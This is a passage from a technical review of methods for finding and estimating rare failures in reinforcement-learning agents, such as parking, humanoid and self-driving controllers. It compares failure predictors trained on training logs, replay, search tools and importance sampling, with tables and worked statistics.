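| Configurations | Best older model | DreamTest | Failure ranked above pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, target slots not used in training | 0.058 | 0.067 | 63% |
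| Parking, starting positions outside the training range | 0.083 | 0.203 | 81% |
| Humanoid, the 20% most unusual torso heights | 0.231 | 0.298 | 78% |
| Humanoid, the 5% most unusual torso heights | 0.303 | 0.327 | 77% |
| DonkeyCar, the 20% of tracks with the most curvature | 0.329 | 0.475 | 75% |

On the ordinary test sets, the probability in the last column was 80% to 83%. It was only slightly lower for most of the unusual configurations, but it fell to 63% for the new parking slots, where DreamTest was no longer clearly better than the best older model. The areas for the humanoid and DonkeyCar were higher than on the ordinary test sets, even though the ranking was slightly worse. The areas were probably higher because failures are more common on unusual poses and winding roads, which raises the area for any ranking.

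The shift was even larger for Uesato and colleagues' driving predictor, because hardly any of its training tracks could occur under the test distribution. The predictor still greatly sped up the search for failures, which suggests that it had learned something general about which track shapes are difficult.

### Why a weak classifier can still be useful

A predictor that misses most failures can still save a tester a great deal of time. Suppose the agent fails on 1% of tracks, and the predictor flags 10% of the failing tracks and 0.2% of the others. The agent then fails on about a third of the flagged tracks, so the tester needs about three runs to find a failure instead of 100. Finding three flagged tracks requires scoring about 1,000 random ones, which takes roughly a second.

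Only the order of the scores matters for this purpose, and the scores themselves are usually poor estimates of probability. One cause is the way developers compensate for the rarity of failures. Indago's training procedure gives each episode a weight of N / (2N_c), where N is the number of episodes and N_c is the number with the same outcome. If 2.5% of the episodes are failures, each failure gets a weight of 20 and each pass a weight of about 0.51, so the two groups count equally. A classifier that fits the weighted data perfectly will give a score s that satisfies

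s / (1 − s) = 39 × q / (1 − q)

where q is the failure probability in the log, and 39 is the ratio of passes to failures. A track with an average failure probability of 2.5% gets a score of 0.5. A track with a probability of 0.1% gets 0.04, and one with 20% gets 0.91. The order is correct, but a tester who took the average score as the failure rate would overestimate it many times over. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, who built a later search tool on Indago's classifier, describe its score as a failure probability. This does little harm in their search, which mostly compares scores with each other.

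Two effects distort DreamTest's scores in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues trained the model on extra failures, which tends to raise the scores. On DonkeyCar, the imagined car sometimes drives past the point where the real one crashed, which pushes scores towards zero. Xu and colleagues therefore use the scores only to rank configurations.

A tester could undo the effect of the weights by solving the equation above for q. But q describes the versions of the agent that played the logged episodes, including their exploration noise. If the final agent is 100 times as reliable as those versions, q will be about 100 times too high. Uesato and colleagues' predictor takes the stage of training into account, but it still typically overestimates the final agent's failure probabilities because it learned from weaker versions.

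## Finding failures by ranking, replay and search

Testers can use the training log in three ways to choose configurations for the final agent to run. They can score new configurations with a failure predictor and run the highest-scoring ones, rerun configurations on which earlier versions failed, or change a configuration step by step until its score is high.

### Ranking newly drawn configurations

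With a perfect predictor, a tester would run the worst track repeatedly. Uesato and colleagues point out that with a real predictor, the highest-scoring track may be hard to find and may not be dangerous. They instead draw n tracks from the distribution in use and run the final agent on the one with the highest score. If the agent passes, they draw n new tracks and repeat, so that one wrongly scored track can't use up the whole test.

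They set n to 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid, and tested five agents on each task. For the humanoid, they used the most reliable version of each agent rather than the last one, which made failures harder to find. The table gives the average number of runs needed to find a failure for the median agent, with the best and worst cases in brackets.

| Task | Random configurations | Ranking | Speed-up |
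|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) | 198 (65 to 250) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) | 3,100 (2,100 to 3,800) |

The gain in time is smaller because the tester has to train the predictor first. For the median driving agent, random testing took 2.7 hours per failure, while ranking took 1.1 minutes plus five minutes of training, making it 27 times as fast. For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours, while ranking took six minutes plus 70 minutes of training, making it 61 times as fast. The tester trains the predictor only once, so the gain grows with the number of failures wanted. Finding ten humanoid failures would take about 32 days with random testing and a little over two hours with ranking.

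Ranking n candidates can find failures at most n times as fast as random testing, however good the predictor is. A random configuration fails with probability p, so the failure probabilities of n candidates add up to np on average. The best candidate's failure probability can't exceed that sum, so finding a failure takes at least 1/(np) runs on average, compared with 1/p for random testing. Uesato and colleagues also tried values of n ten times smaller and ten times larger, so their predictor can be compared with this limit.

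| Task | n | Fewest runs possible with any predictor | Runs needed by the median agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 100 | 10 | 23 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 1 | 5 |
| Driving | 10,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Humanoid | 1,000 | 110 | 173 |
| Humanoid | 10,000 | 11 | 33 |
| Humanoid | 100,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

With 1,000 candidate poses, the humanoid predictor came fairly close to the limit. With 100,000, it needed about ten times as many runs as the limit, probably because the highest of so many scores is often too high by luck. More candidates still helped in both tasks. But a larger n concentrates the test on a smaller part of the configuration space, so the tester depends more on the predictor being right about that part.

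In *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) independently tested ranking on an agent that must brake a car before it hits an obstacle 100 metres away. Only the car's initial speed varied in one version of the task, while the other version added a patch of road with different friction. They searched for 100 failures with each method and reported the average number of runs per failure.

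| Task | Random | Ranking | Mixture model | Ranking and mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant friction | 10,738 | 6 | 3,991 | 3 |
| Patch with different friction | 22,252 | 36 | 4 | 5 |

The constant-friction task may have been too easy a test. Only about one initial speed in 10,700 is above 79 miles per hour, so the failures may have been just the fastest cars, which almost any predictor would rank first. Vardhan and Sztipanovits also found that the predictor's quality varied widely between training runs. They attribute this to the agent's uneven improvement, which can make earlier failures a poor guide to later ones.

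They fitted their mixture model, a probability distribution made up of two or three normal distributions, to the recorded failures alone. Drawing test cases from it worked very well on the road with a patch. On the other road it was hundreds of times slower than ranking, and they suggest that such a model does poorly when the recorded failures lie far from the final agent's. Alternating between the two methods, and adding each failure found by ranking to the mixture model, worked well on both roads. Even without that sharing, alternating takes at most about twice as many runs as the better method alone, so it is useful when a tester doesn't know which method will work.

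### Replaying recorded failures

In replay, the tester reruns the final agent on configurations that earlier versions failed, without needing a predictor. Uesato and colleagues started with failures from the machine that used the least exploration noise, most recent first, then moved to noisier machines. Ordering the failures by date alone worked slightly worse.

Replay took about 10,000 runs to find a failure in the median humanoid agent, 11 times fewer than random testing but 300 times more than ranking. One of the five agents did not fail in any of the recorded failure cases when they were replayed. Uesato and colleagues then switched to random poses for that agent, and the total reached about 220,000 runs, more than random testing alone took for any of the five. In driving, replay had almost no cases to draw on, because very few of the training tracks could occur in use and the agent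 had failed on none of those.

Biagiola and Tonella had more success with replay on some of their agents. After they dropped the first 30% of training, their logs contained 206 parking failures, 270 humanoid failures and 194 DonkeyCar failures. Replay triggered an average of 31, 1 and 13 failures, respectively, in the final agents. On parking, replay found more failures than any of their searches did.

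Biagiola and Tonella found a single humanoid failure, whereas Xu and colleagues' humanoid fell again on about 41% of its logged failures. These results may not conflict, because the two groups used different logs and Biagiola and Tonella counted a pose only if the robot fell in more than five of ten runs. A pose on which the robot falls 41% of the time would meet that rule only about 18% of the time.

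Replay found far fewer failures in the agents that Biagiola and Tonella trained on easier tasks, with an average of one in parking, one in humanoid and two in driving. The parking and driving logs held few failures to replay. The humanoid log held 318, so that agent had learned to handle nearly all of its recorded failures. Vardhan and Sztipanovits likewise say that a well-trained agent generally passes replay.

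Replay is a regression test, which in software engineering means a check that old faults have not returned. It shows whether the final agent can handle specific configurations it once failed on. When outcomes are random, one rerun without a failure is weak evidence even of this. It takes 29 such reruns to rule out, with 95% confidence, a 10% chance of failure on a single track.

Replay can't measure the failure rate, because the tester chose configurations that had led to failure before. The first parking agent failed on at least 15% of its recorded failures but only about 1% of random layouts. Replay can also underestimate the failure rate, as it did for the humanoid that passed every replayed configuration but still fell on new poses.

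### Changing configurations step by step

A configuration that the final agent now passes may be close to one that it fails. Suppose an early version of the parking agent failed when the target space was at one end of the car park, beside another parked car. The final agent has learned to park there, but it may fail if the tester makes the car start facing the other way. Biagiola and Tonella built Indago to make such changes automatically, using two search methods.

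Hill climbing starts from one configuration, either a random one or a recorded failure. The program makes several copies, changes each slightly, and scores them all with the failure predictor. It keeps the configuration with the highest score and repeats the process until time runs out. The final agent runs only after this search, on the best configuration found.

Genetic search works on a population of configurations. In each round, the program keeps some of the highest-scoring ones unchanged. It then picks pairs of good configurations, swaps parts between them, and makes small random changes to the results. For example, it might combine the target space from one parking layout with the starting direction and parked cars from another. It also replaces the lowest-scoring configurations with recorded failures so that the population doesn't become too uniform.

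Both methods can make changes at random or by saliency, the derivative of the predictor's score with respect to each number in the configuration. For example, if the score is most sensitive to the car's starting direction and rises with that number, the program increases the number.

Biagiola and Tonella produced 100 configurations with each method and repeated this ten times. Every method had five seconds to find each configuration for parking and the humanoid, and 30 seconds for DonkeyCar. The table gives the average number of failures per 100 configurations. All the searches in the table use saliency.

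| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing from random configurations | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Hill climbing from recorded failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic search from random configurations | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Genetic search from recorded failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Biagiola and Tonella found that starting from recorded failures produced significantly more failures in eight of 12 comparisons and never significantly fewer. These comparisons covered all their settings, including those without saliency.

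The effectiveness of ranking depended on the kind of configuration. Parking layouts consist mostly of whole numbers with few restrictions, so a program can generate and score a great many in five seconds. Most random DonkeyCar tracks break some rule, such as the rule that a track can't cross itself, but a small change to a valid track often leaves it valid. Humanoid configurations have 47 continuous numbers, too many for random sampling to cover the possibilities well.

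That explanation for the humanoid can't be complete, because Uesato and colleagues got their largest gain from ranking on a humanoid. They had far more training episodes to learn from. The rule requiring more than five falls in ten runs probably also lowered the failure count. When Xu and colleagues ran each pose only once, they found about 12 failures in 50 runs by ranking with the same kind of classifier.

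Biagiola and Tonella tested search without good starting points by running hill climbing from random configurations on the agents trained on easier tasks. With the pass-or-fail classifier, the search found three failures per 100 configurations for each agent. With a model that predicts how close the agent comes to failure, it found three for parking, 12 for the humanoid and 10 for driving. The log was therefore still useful for finding failures in these agents, even though replay found almost none.

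Ranking draws every candidate from the distribution in use, so each failure it finds is in a configuration the agent could plausibly meet. Search lacks this advantage because it uses the score to choose configurations, regardless of how likely they are. Indago rejects invalid configurations, but a valid track may still almost never occur, and a count of such failures has no known relation to p.

### Searching over whole episodes

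The STARLA tool of Zolfagharian and colleagues searches over entire episodes instead of starting configurations. The search starts with a population of 1,500 runs of the final agent. STARLA uses the training log only as part of the data to train its failure predictor.

The main difficulty is combining two episodes into one that could happen. STARLA first groups situations together if, for each available action, the agent expects about the same future reward in all of them. It then picks a step in one episode, finds a step from the same group in another, and joins the beginning of one episode to the end of the other at those steps. STARLA also changes single situations slightly, for instance by moving the cart a little, and runs the agent from there.

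STARLA's search favours episodes with a low reward, a high predicted chance of failure, or actions about which the agent was uncertain. It measures uncertainty by the gap in probability between the chosen action and the next most likely one, with a smaller gap meaning greater uncertainty. After at most ten rounds, STARLA runs the resulting episodes in the simulator and discards those that the agent would not produce.

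Zolfagharian and colleagues compared STARLA with the same number of random runs. The pole-balancing agent failed in 2,367 of about 5,400 episodes with STARLA and 1,789 with random testing. The Mountain Car agent failed in 466 of about 2,900 episodes with STARLA and 390 with random testing. When they included the 1,500 initial runs in the comparison, STARLA's advantage on Mountain Car fell from 19% to 11%. The pole-balancing agent already failed in about a third of random episodes, which limited the possible gain.

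Some of the reported failures also depend on a lenient rule for replaying episodes. If the agent chose a different action from the one in the constructed episode, STARLA showed it the situation from that episode instead of the simulator's actual situation. If the agent then chose the expected action, the episode continued. Zolfagharian and colleagues justify this by noting that real sensors are imperfect and the two situations were usually similar. However, an agent that failed after being shown a slightly wrong situation might have succeeded if it had been shown the actual one.

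### New failures and rediscovered ones

A search that starts from recorded failures can return one of them unchanged. If a recorded failure has the highest score in the population, genetic search carries it over from round to round. The final agent may then fail on it again, and the tester counts the search as a success even though the configuration was already in the log.

Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They count a failure as novel only if the final agent fails and the configuration differs from every failed configuration in the log, after rounding each number to four decimal places. They tested genetic search on DonkeyCar with DreamTest, their predictor that generates imagined episodes. On average, 36.8 of 50 test runs ended in failure, of which 33.0 were exact replays and 3.8 were novel. Ranking with the same predictor found 12.2 novel failures. Genetic search therefore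 found about a third as many novel failures as ranking, though counting replays would make it look about three times as effective.

This raises doubts about the 42 DonkeyCar failures that Indago's genetic search found in 100 configurations, since Biagiola and Tonella did not subtract replays. Their ranking and random methods don't have this problem, because a newly drawn track is very unlikely to match a recorded one.

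The next table gives the average number of novel failures that Xu and colleagues found in 50 runs. The predictors in it are averages of ten separately trained models.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest with ranking | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| DreamTest with genetic search | 10.1 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| DreamTest with hill climbing | 14.5 | 19.9 | 4.7 |
| Best combination with an older predictor | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
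| Best method without a predictor | 0.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |

At its best, ranking with DreamTest found 14.5, 21.5 and 12.2 failures for the three agents, compared with 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 for the older predictors. The difference could be due to chance for the humanoid (21.5 against 17.6) but probably not for the other two agents. Averaging ten models helped a great deal, since ranking with a single DreamTest model found only 12.7 humanoid failures. Averaging helps because ten models are unlikely to all overrate the same poses.

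No search method was best for every agent. Hill climbing was clearly best for parking, but on DonkeyCar it took 30 to 40 hours to produce 50 tracks, because the program kept failing to find valid changes to the recorded tracks. Ranking took under half an hour and found more than twice as many novel failures.

In the DonkeyCar experiments, even new runs of the final agent gave a misleading failure rate when the track configurations came from the log. The agent failed on 12.8% of the logged tracks that Xu and colleagues reran. At that rate, 50 runs would produce about six failures, but random testing found fewer than one. The logged tracks must have been considerably harder than those the track generator produced for the random test.

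### Different kinds of failure

An engineer would rather have five different kinds of crash than 50 versions of the same one, but the novelty rule excludes only exact copies. A track with one bend of 15.3 degrees instead of 15.2 counts as new, even if the car leaves the road at the same place for the same reason.

Testers try to count the kinds of failure by grouping similar failures automatically. Biagiola and Tonella recorded the car's path or the robot's height during each failed episode, then clustered these records. In the parking failures, the agent ran out of time before reaching the space at the right angle in one case and hit the neighbouring car in another. Among the humanoid failures, one robot sank steadily and fell after about 70 steps, while another recovered from a partial fall and fell after about 200.

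They report the share of groups in which a method found at least one failure, and how evenly its failures were spread. If η_i is the share of failures in group i and there are k groups, the evenness is

−(η_1 log η_1 + … + η_k log η_k) / log k

which is 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 if all the failures are in one group. With two groups, a split of nine failures to one gives 0.47. On DonkeyCar, hill climbing from recorded failures found 11 failures with an evenness of 0.87. Genetic search found 42 with an evenness of 0.13, so most of them were probably the same crash again. Biagiola and Tonella therefore recommend hill climbing unless the number of failures is all that matters. They also found that replay and search tended to produce failures in different groups, or in different proportions, and advise developers to use both.

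Indago-Nexus, the later tool by Bartlett and colleagues, scores each configuration on predicted failure and on how much it differs from configurations already chosen. It uses a genetic search to look for configurations that no other candidate beats on both scores. It then picks either the one with the highest failure score or the one that best balances the two. Picking the balanced one generally produced more varied failures.

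In a comparison over 50 repetitions, Indago-Nexus found fewer parking failures than Indago's genetic search (a median of 10 against 14.5), but its failures fell into seven groups and Indago's into five. For the self-driving car, the median number of groups was 5.5 for Indago-Nexus and three for Indago. For the humanoid, both tools found only one group. Bartlett and colleagues also report that Indago-Nexus took 67% less time to find its first driving failure. That figure may be too high, because they ran a few driving settings on a different, considerably faster computer.

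The number of groups depends on how finely the clustering program divides the failures. Biagiola and Tonella let a statistical rule choose the number, as did Bartlett and colleagues. Xu and colleagues instead repeated the count for every number from 2 to 40, using only novel failures. With ranking, DreamTest covered the most groups at almost every setting for parking and the humanoid. On DonkeyCar, several older predictors covered more when there were a few broad groups, but DreamTest did better when there were many narrow ones. With genetic search on DonkeyCar, DreamTest covered an average of only 1.1 groups, compared with 4.8 with ranking. Its accurate predictor may have kept the search close to a known crash, while the errors of weaker predictors let the search move farther away.

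DreamTest's lead in variety comes partly from finding more failures. A method that finds 20 failures will usually cover more groups than one that finds 10, even if both draw from the same mix. The groups also describe how the agent failed rather than why. For example, two cars can leave the road at the same bend, one because it misjudged the curve and the other because it was already going too fast.

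A failure is only useful for improving the agent if the agent could have succeeded. Biagiola and Tonella checked whether it could by resuming training on the configurations their methods had found. In every case the agent learned to handle them, so the failures came from real weaknesses in the agent rather than impossible tasks. Retraining adds these configurations to the training log, so the developers have to search again with the retrained agent.

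## Estimating the failure rate with fresh runs aimed by the predictor

A search for crashes does not measure the failure rate p. To estimate p, the tester can draw tracks at random, with known probabilities that are higher for tracks the failure predictor scores highly, and then weight each crash to correct for the uneven sampling.

The final agent drives every track in the test, so the training log affects only the choice of tracks. Even with a poor predictor, the estimate is correct on average, but any single estimate can be badly wrong.

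### Weighting configurations instead of actions

Let P(x) be the probability of meeting track x in use, and q(x) the probability that the tester draws it. The distribution q is called the proposal distribution. The importance weight of a run on track x is W = P(x)/q(x), so if the tester draws a track ten times as often as it occurs in use, a crash on it counts as a tenth of a crash. After n runs, the estimate is

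(W_1 C_1 + W_2 C_2 + … + W_n C_n) / n

where C is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The formula looks like the one for reweighting logged episodes, but each weight is now a single ratio instead of a product over every step. The tester needs no action probabilities, and long episodes cause no collapse. The expected value of each weighted outcome is

Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × f\*(x) = Σ P(x) f\*(x) = p

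This holds for any proposal q that meets the support condition, which requires q(x) > 0 wherever P(x) f\*(x) > 0. The tester may leave out tracks on which the agent can't fail, but nobody knows in advance which tracks those are, so it is safer to give every track that can occur some chance of selection.

### Why the best proposal contains a square root

The variance of one weighted outcome is E[(WC)²] − p². Because C is 0 or 1, C² equals C, and its average on track x is f\*(x). Therefore

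E[(WC)²] = Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)]² × f\*(x) = Σ P(x)² f\*(x) / q(x)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum can't be smaller than [Σ P(x) √f\*(x)]². It reaches that minimum when

q(x) = P(x) √f\*(x) / Σ P(x′) √f\*(x′)

which is the optimal proposal that Uesato and colleagues derive.

The square root makes no difference if outcomes are deterministic, because f\*(x) is then always 0 or 1 and equals its own square root. The best proposal draws only failing tracks, and every run gives an estimate of exactly p. Kim and colleagues omit the square root, stating the optimum as proportional to P(x) f\*(x), although their language models' answers are partly random. The omission probably matters little in their experiments, because they take a majority vote over several answers, which removes much of the randomness.

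For a car with random outcomes, leaving out the square root can cancel the whole benefit. Suppose every track carries some risk. If the proposal is proportional to P(x) f\*(x), a crash on track x gets the weight p/f\*(x), and E[(WC)²] is exactly p, the same as in fresh sampling. The test visits dangerous tracks so often that the few crashes elsewhere get very large weights. More generally, with a proposal proportional to P(x) f\*(x)^α, E[(WC)²] is the average of f\*^α times the average of f\*^(1−α). This product is the same for α and 1 − α, and it is smallest at α = 1/2, which is the square root.

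The earlier car crashes in half its runs on the hardest 1% of tracks and in one run in 1,000 on the rest. The best proposal spends 18% of the runs on hard tracks, and counts a crash there as 0.054 of a crash and a crash elsewhere as 1.2. Reaching a relative standard error of 10% takes about 4,000 runs, compared with 16,600 for fresh sampling. Even a perfect predictor cuts the number of runs only about fourfold, because a sixth of the crashes happen on ordinary tracks, where they remain hard to observe. If the car crashed only once in a million runs on ordinary tracks, the reduction would be about 125-fold.

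### Drawing the tracks

A tester can't list every possible track, but can generate random ones cheaply. Uesato and colleagues use rejection sampling, which needs nothing more.

1. Draw a track from the distribution in use and compute the predictor's score f(x).
2. Accept the track with probability f(x)^α. Otherwise discard it and draw another.
3. Run the final agent on the accepted track. If it fails, add 1/f(x)^α to a running total S.
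4. After T runs, score a much larger set of newly drawn tracks without running the agent on them, and let M be the average of f(x)^α.
5. Report M × S/T as the failure rate.

The accepted tracks follow a distribution proportional to P(x) f(x)^α, and each has weight M/f(x)^α. With a perfect predictor and α = 1/2, the test in the car example accepts about one track in 26. A rejected track takes only the time needed to score it.

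The exponent α lets the tester decide how much to trust the scores. At α = 0 the procedure is fresh sampling, and larger values concentrate the runs on high-scoring tracks. Uesato and colleagues suggest a value above 1/2 if the predictor overestimates failure probabilities and a value below 1/2 if it underestimates them.

### How many runs the method saves

Uesato and colleagues measured how many runs each method needed for a 95% chance of estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three. For driving, fresh sampling took 11,000 runs and aimed sampling took 750, about 14 times fewer. For the humanoid, the figures were 510,000 and 15,000, or 34 times fewer. At the simulation speed implied by their search results, the humanoid test would take about 15 days with fresh sampling and ten and a half hours with aimed sampling, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Fresh sampling would have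 taken more runs than training the humanoid did, while aimed sampling took about a twentieth as many as training.

The fresh-sampling figure agrees with theory. The observed number of failures has a 95% chance of falling within a factor of three of the expected number once the expected number reaches nearly five. An agent that fails once in 110,000 runs needs about 510,000 runs to reach that expected number.

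The predictor reduces the number of runs much less here than in search, where the same kind of predictor cut the humanoid runs per failure about 3,100-fold. This is because an estimate has to include all the agent's weaknesses in the right proportions, while a search only has to find one. Uesato and colleagues argue that their results show good coverage, since missing a kind of failure would have made the estimates vary wildly. That argument is sound for these agents because the researchers had measured p separately, with 5 million fresh driving runs and 20 million fresh humanoid runs. A tester who has only the 15,000 aimed runs has no separate measurement to compare the estimates with.

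Aimed sampling saves the most runs when failures are concentrated. Kim and colleagues tested language models on arithmetic problems with interchangeable names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of a small OpenAI model's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. Aimed sampling needed up to 156 times fewer runs than fresh sampling to produce an equally narrow interval, and fewer than half as many in most cases. It saved almost no runs on a problem that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed 2.6% of the time, where the failures were spread widely.

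Kim and colleagues had no log of weaker versions, so they learned the proposal from the tested model by repeatedly sampling inputs and shifting the proposal towards those that caused failures. This works only if failures are common enough to find, so it can't be used for the humanoid.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* used a learned risk score to choose the terrain in about 120,000 test runs of the Go2 robot. The original policy failed at least 681 of them, whereas fresh sampling would have produced about 43 failures. Because the 681 failures have different weights, they give a less precise estimate of the failure rate than 681 fresh failures would.

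### Choosing among 50 checkpoints

Uesato and colleagues also used aimed sampling to look for the most reliable of their 50 humanoid checkpoints. With fresh sampling, 36 of the 50 had not failed after about 500,000 episodes in total, so the tester could only choose among those 36 at random. Divided evenly, that total gives each checkpoint 10,000 episodes, far too few to detect a failure rate of 1 in 110,000.

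Aimed sampling soon produced failures in the weak checkpoints, which ruled those checkpoints out. The checkpoint it selected was more than three times as reliable as the one selected by fresh sampling. The true advantage may be larger, because Uesato and colleagues assigned a failure rate of 1 in 160,000 to the two checkpoints that never failed in their long reference runs.

Selection bias still affects the winner's estimated failure rate, so the developers need new runs to find out how reliable the winner is. The ranking could also be wrong if the checkpoints differ mainly on tracks that the predictor wrongly predicts to be safe.

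### When the predictor overlooks a region

Suppose 1% of tracks lie in region A, where the final agent fails on 1% of its runs, and the other 99% lie in region B, where it fails once in 10,000 runs. The true failure rate is about 0.0002, and each region contributes about half. The predictor gives a failure probability of 0.04 in region A, which is four times too high, and 0.000001 in region B, which is 100 times too low. With α = 1/2, the expected results of a test of 1,000 runs are as follows:

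| Region | Runs | Weight of a failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 669 | 0.015 | 6.7 |
| B | 331 | 3.0 | 0.033 |

In about 97% of tests, no run in region B fails, so the estimate comes only from the six or seven failures in region A and is about 0.0001, half the true rate. In the other 3%, there is usually a single failure in region B, which raises the estimate to about 0.0031, about 15 times the true rate. The average over many tests is right, since 0.97 × 0.0001 + 0.03 × 0.0031 is about 0.0002. But a developer normally runs only one test, which will almost always underestimate the failure rate by about half.

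The test's error bars don't reveal the problem, because the tester computes the standard error from the spread of the observed outcomes. Usually the only nonzero outcomes are a few failures with weights of 0.015, so the calculated standard error is about 0.00004 and the 95% upper bound is about 0.00016, which is below the true rate. The actual standard error is 0.00055, 14 times larger, because nearly all of it comes from an event that the usual sample doesn't contain.

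Adding runs eventually helps, but at first it makes this problem worse. With 10,000 runs, there is a 72% chance of seeing no failure in region B. In that case, the estimate would again be about 0.0001, but the calculated standard error would be 0.000012, so the true rate would be about eight standard errors away. On average, the first failure in region B appears after 30,000 aimed runs, compared with 10,000 fresh runs without aiming.

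A fresh test of 1,000 runs is also imprecise, and it has an 82% chance of containing no failures. If it contains none, it still gives a correct upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. The tester can get a similarly valid bound from the aimed test by treating region B separately. With 331 clean runs there, region B's failure probability could still be as high as 0.9%, and so could the overall failure rate. This bound is three times the one from fresh sampling and more than 50 times the one from the calculated standard error.

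A quicker check is to calculate how much one more failure would change the estimate. The tester can do this because the weights of the passes are known as well as those of the failures. Here, a single failure in region B would add 0.003 to an estimate of 0.0001, making it about 30 times larger. An estimate this sensitive to one failure depends heavily on the predictor being right.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underestimates the failure probability of some configurations, the estimated failure rate will often be too low. They add that their predictor usually overestimates. But a uniform overestimate doesn't change the proposal, so the estimate can still be too low if the predictor scores region B too low relative to region A.

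A training log can easily produce this kind of error. *BlinkMimic* (2026), a paper on training humanoid robots to follow recorded movements, describes a mismatch between failures in training and in deployment. The training policy acts with added noise under randomised conditions, so its failure statistics give no extra weight to moments in a movement where only the deployed policy fails. To fix this, the paper runs the deployed policy under deployment conditions and counts where it fails.

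### Missed regions in practice

*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) describes simulated tests of a system that pulls an F-16 fighter jet out of a dive, with drifting errors added to the aircraft's sensors. The aircraft failed in about 6 of every 10,000 runs, either by hitting the ground or by stalling. Two standard methods, which fit a mixture of normal distributions to the failures found so far, generated only stalls and missed the region where the aircraft hits the ground. Their estimates of the failure rate were at least 99.8% too low and barely varied across 50 trials.

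The missing ground collisions may not explain the whole error. The configuration had 202 dimensions, and importance weights tend to degenerate in that many dimensions. The usual checks would not have caught the problem, because the repeated trials agreed almost perfectly and the faulty proposals scored higher than the better ones on a measure of how well they covered the true failures. A simpler kind of mixture, which Kruse and colleagues recommend, found both kinds of failure but gave estimates 49% to 64% too low on average. Fresh sampling would have done better than any of these methods. With the roughly 109,000 runs that one of the faulty methods used, it would be expected to find 66 failures and give a relative standard error of about 12%.

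*Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) gives a smaller example, a two-dimensional test problem with three separate failure regions, one of which is easy to miss. In the hardest version, the standard method's average estimate was 24% off, although its estimates varied by only 7% between repetitions. Doubling the number of components in the mixture increased the error to 31%. Adding a heavy-tailed distribution, which sends some early samples far from the known failures, reduced the error to 8% but left the estimates varying by 15%, so a tester who chose the more consistent method would have chosen the less accurate one.

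Tests on physical robots are harder to judge because they are so small. In the experiments on self-improving robot policies, a robot arm had 50 trials at putting a banana on a plate, and the original policy's weighted failure rate was 11%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 17%. That interval is narrower than 50 fresh trials would normally give, which is about 9 points either way. But the effective sample size, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread, was only 12.4. It is calculated as

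(W_1 + … + W_n)² / (W_1² + … + W_n²)

Both figures can be right if the failures mostly occur in scenes with low weights, as the risk model predicts. The reported intervals do not include uncertainty about the risk model, so they are too narrow if it is wrong about the heavily weighted scenes. The same model was also used to select the training data and to determine which of two policies would control the robot, so a scene it wrongly rated as safe would get little attention in training, in use or in testing.

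### Mixing in natural sampling

The most common safeguard is a defensive mixture, in which the tester draws a fixed share δ of the runs from the distribution in use and the rest from the aimed proposal, written q_f here:

q(x) = δ P(x) + (1 − δ) q_f(x)

The support condition holds because the tester can now draw any track that occurs in use. Since q(x) is at least δ P(x), no weight can exceed 1/δ, so E[(WC)²] is at most p/δ. When failures are rare, the tester therefore needs at most about 1/δ times as many runs as fresh sampling, however bad the predictor is. With a good predictor, the natural runs are mostly wasted, and the test needs about 1/(1 − δ) times as many runs as a fully aimed one. Setting δ to 1/2 limits both increases to roughly a factor of two.

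Results from Kim and colleagues give an idea of how much a larger natural share reduces the saving over fresh sampling. In their most favourable case, the saving was 156-fold with a natural share of 10%, 85-fold with 30% and 83-fold with 50%. In a more typical case, it fell only from 16-fold to 14-fold. They also checked their 99% intervals against a very precise reference value, and close to 99% of them contained it. However, they reported only settings that passed this check, and a tester without a reference value couldn't filter results this way.

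*Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) proves that the estimate from a mixture of this kind stays unbiased when the aimed part is learned from data. The error bounds depend on the sum of two terms. The first grows with the error of the learned proposal and shrinks as δ increases. The second, δ/(1 − δ), grows with δ. A tester who trusts the predictor less should therefore choose a larger natural share δ.

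Even with the mixture, a small test can still give false reassurance. The next table applies several designs to the example with regions A and B, where the true failure rate is 0.0002.

| Test of 1,000 runs | Runs in region B | Weight of a failure there | Chance of seeing none there | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sampling | 990 | 1.0 | 91% | 0.00045 |
| Aimed by the predictor | 331 | 3.0 | 97% | 0.00055 |
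| Half aimed, half natural | 660 | 1.5 | 94% | 0.00039 |
| Aimed, with no score below 0.0001 | 832 | 1.2 | 92% | 0.00035 |
| Aimed by a perfect predictor | 908 | 1.1 | 91% | 0.00034 |

The mixture has a lower standard error than either of its parts. But a tester who uses it still has a 94% chance of seeing no failures in region B, because 1,000 runs are too few for any of these designs.

Limiting the weights does allow a valid upper bound. The Clopper–Pearson bound no longer applies, because weighted outcomes aren't simply 0 or 1. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a replacement from a general inequality for bounded quantities. If p̂ is the estimate and V the sample variance of the weighted outcomes, then with probability at least 1 − β,

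p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β) / n) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)δ)

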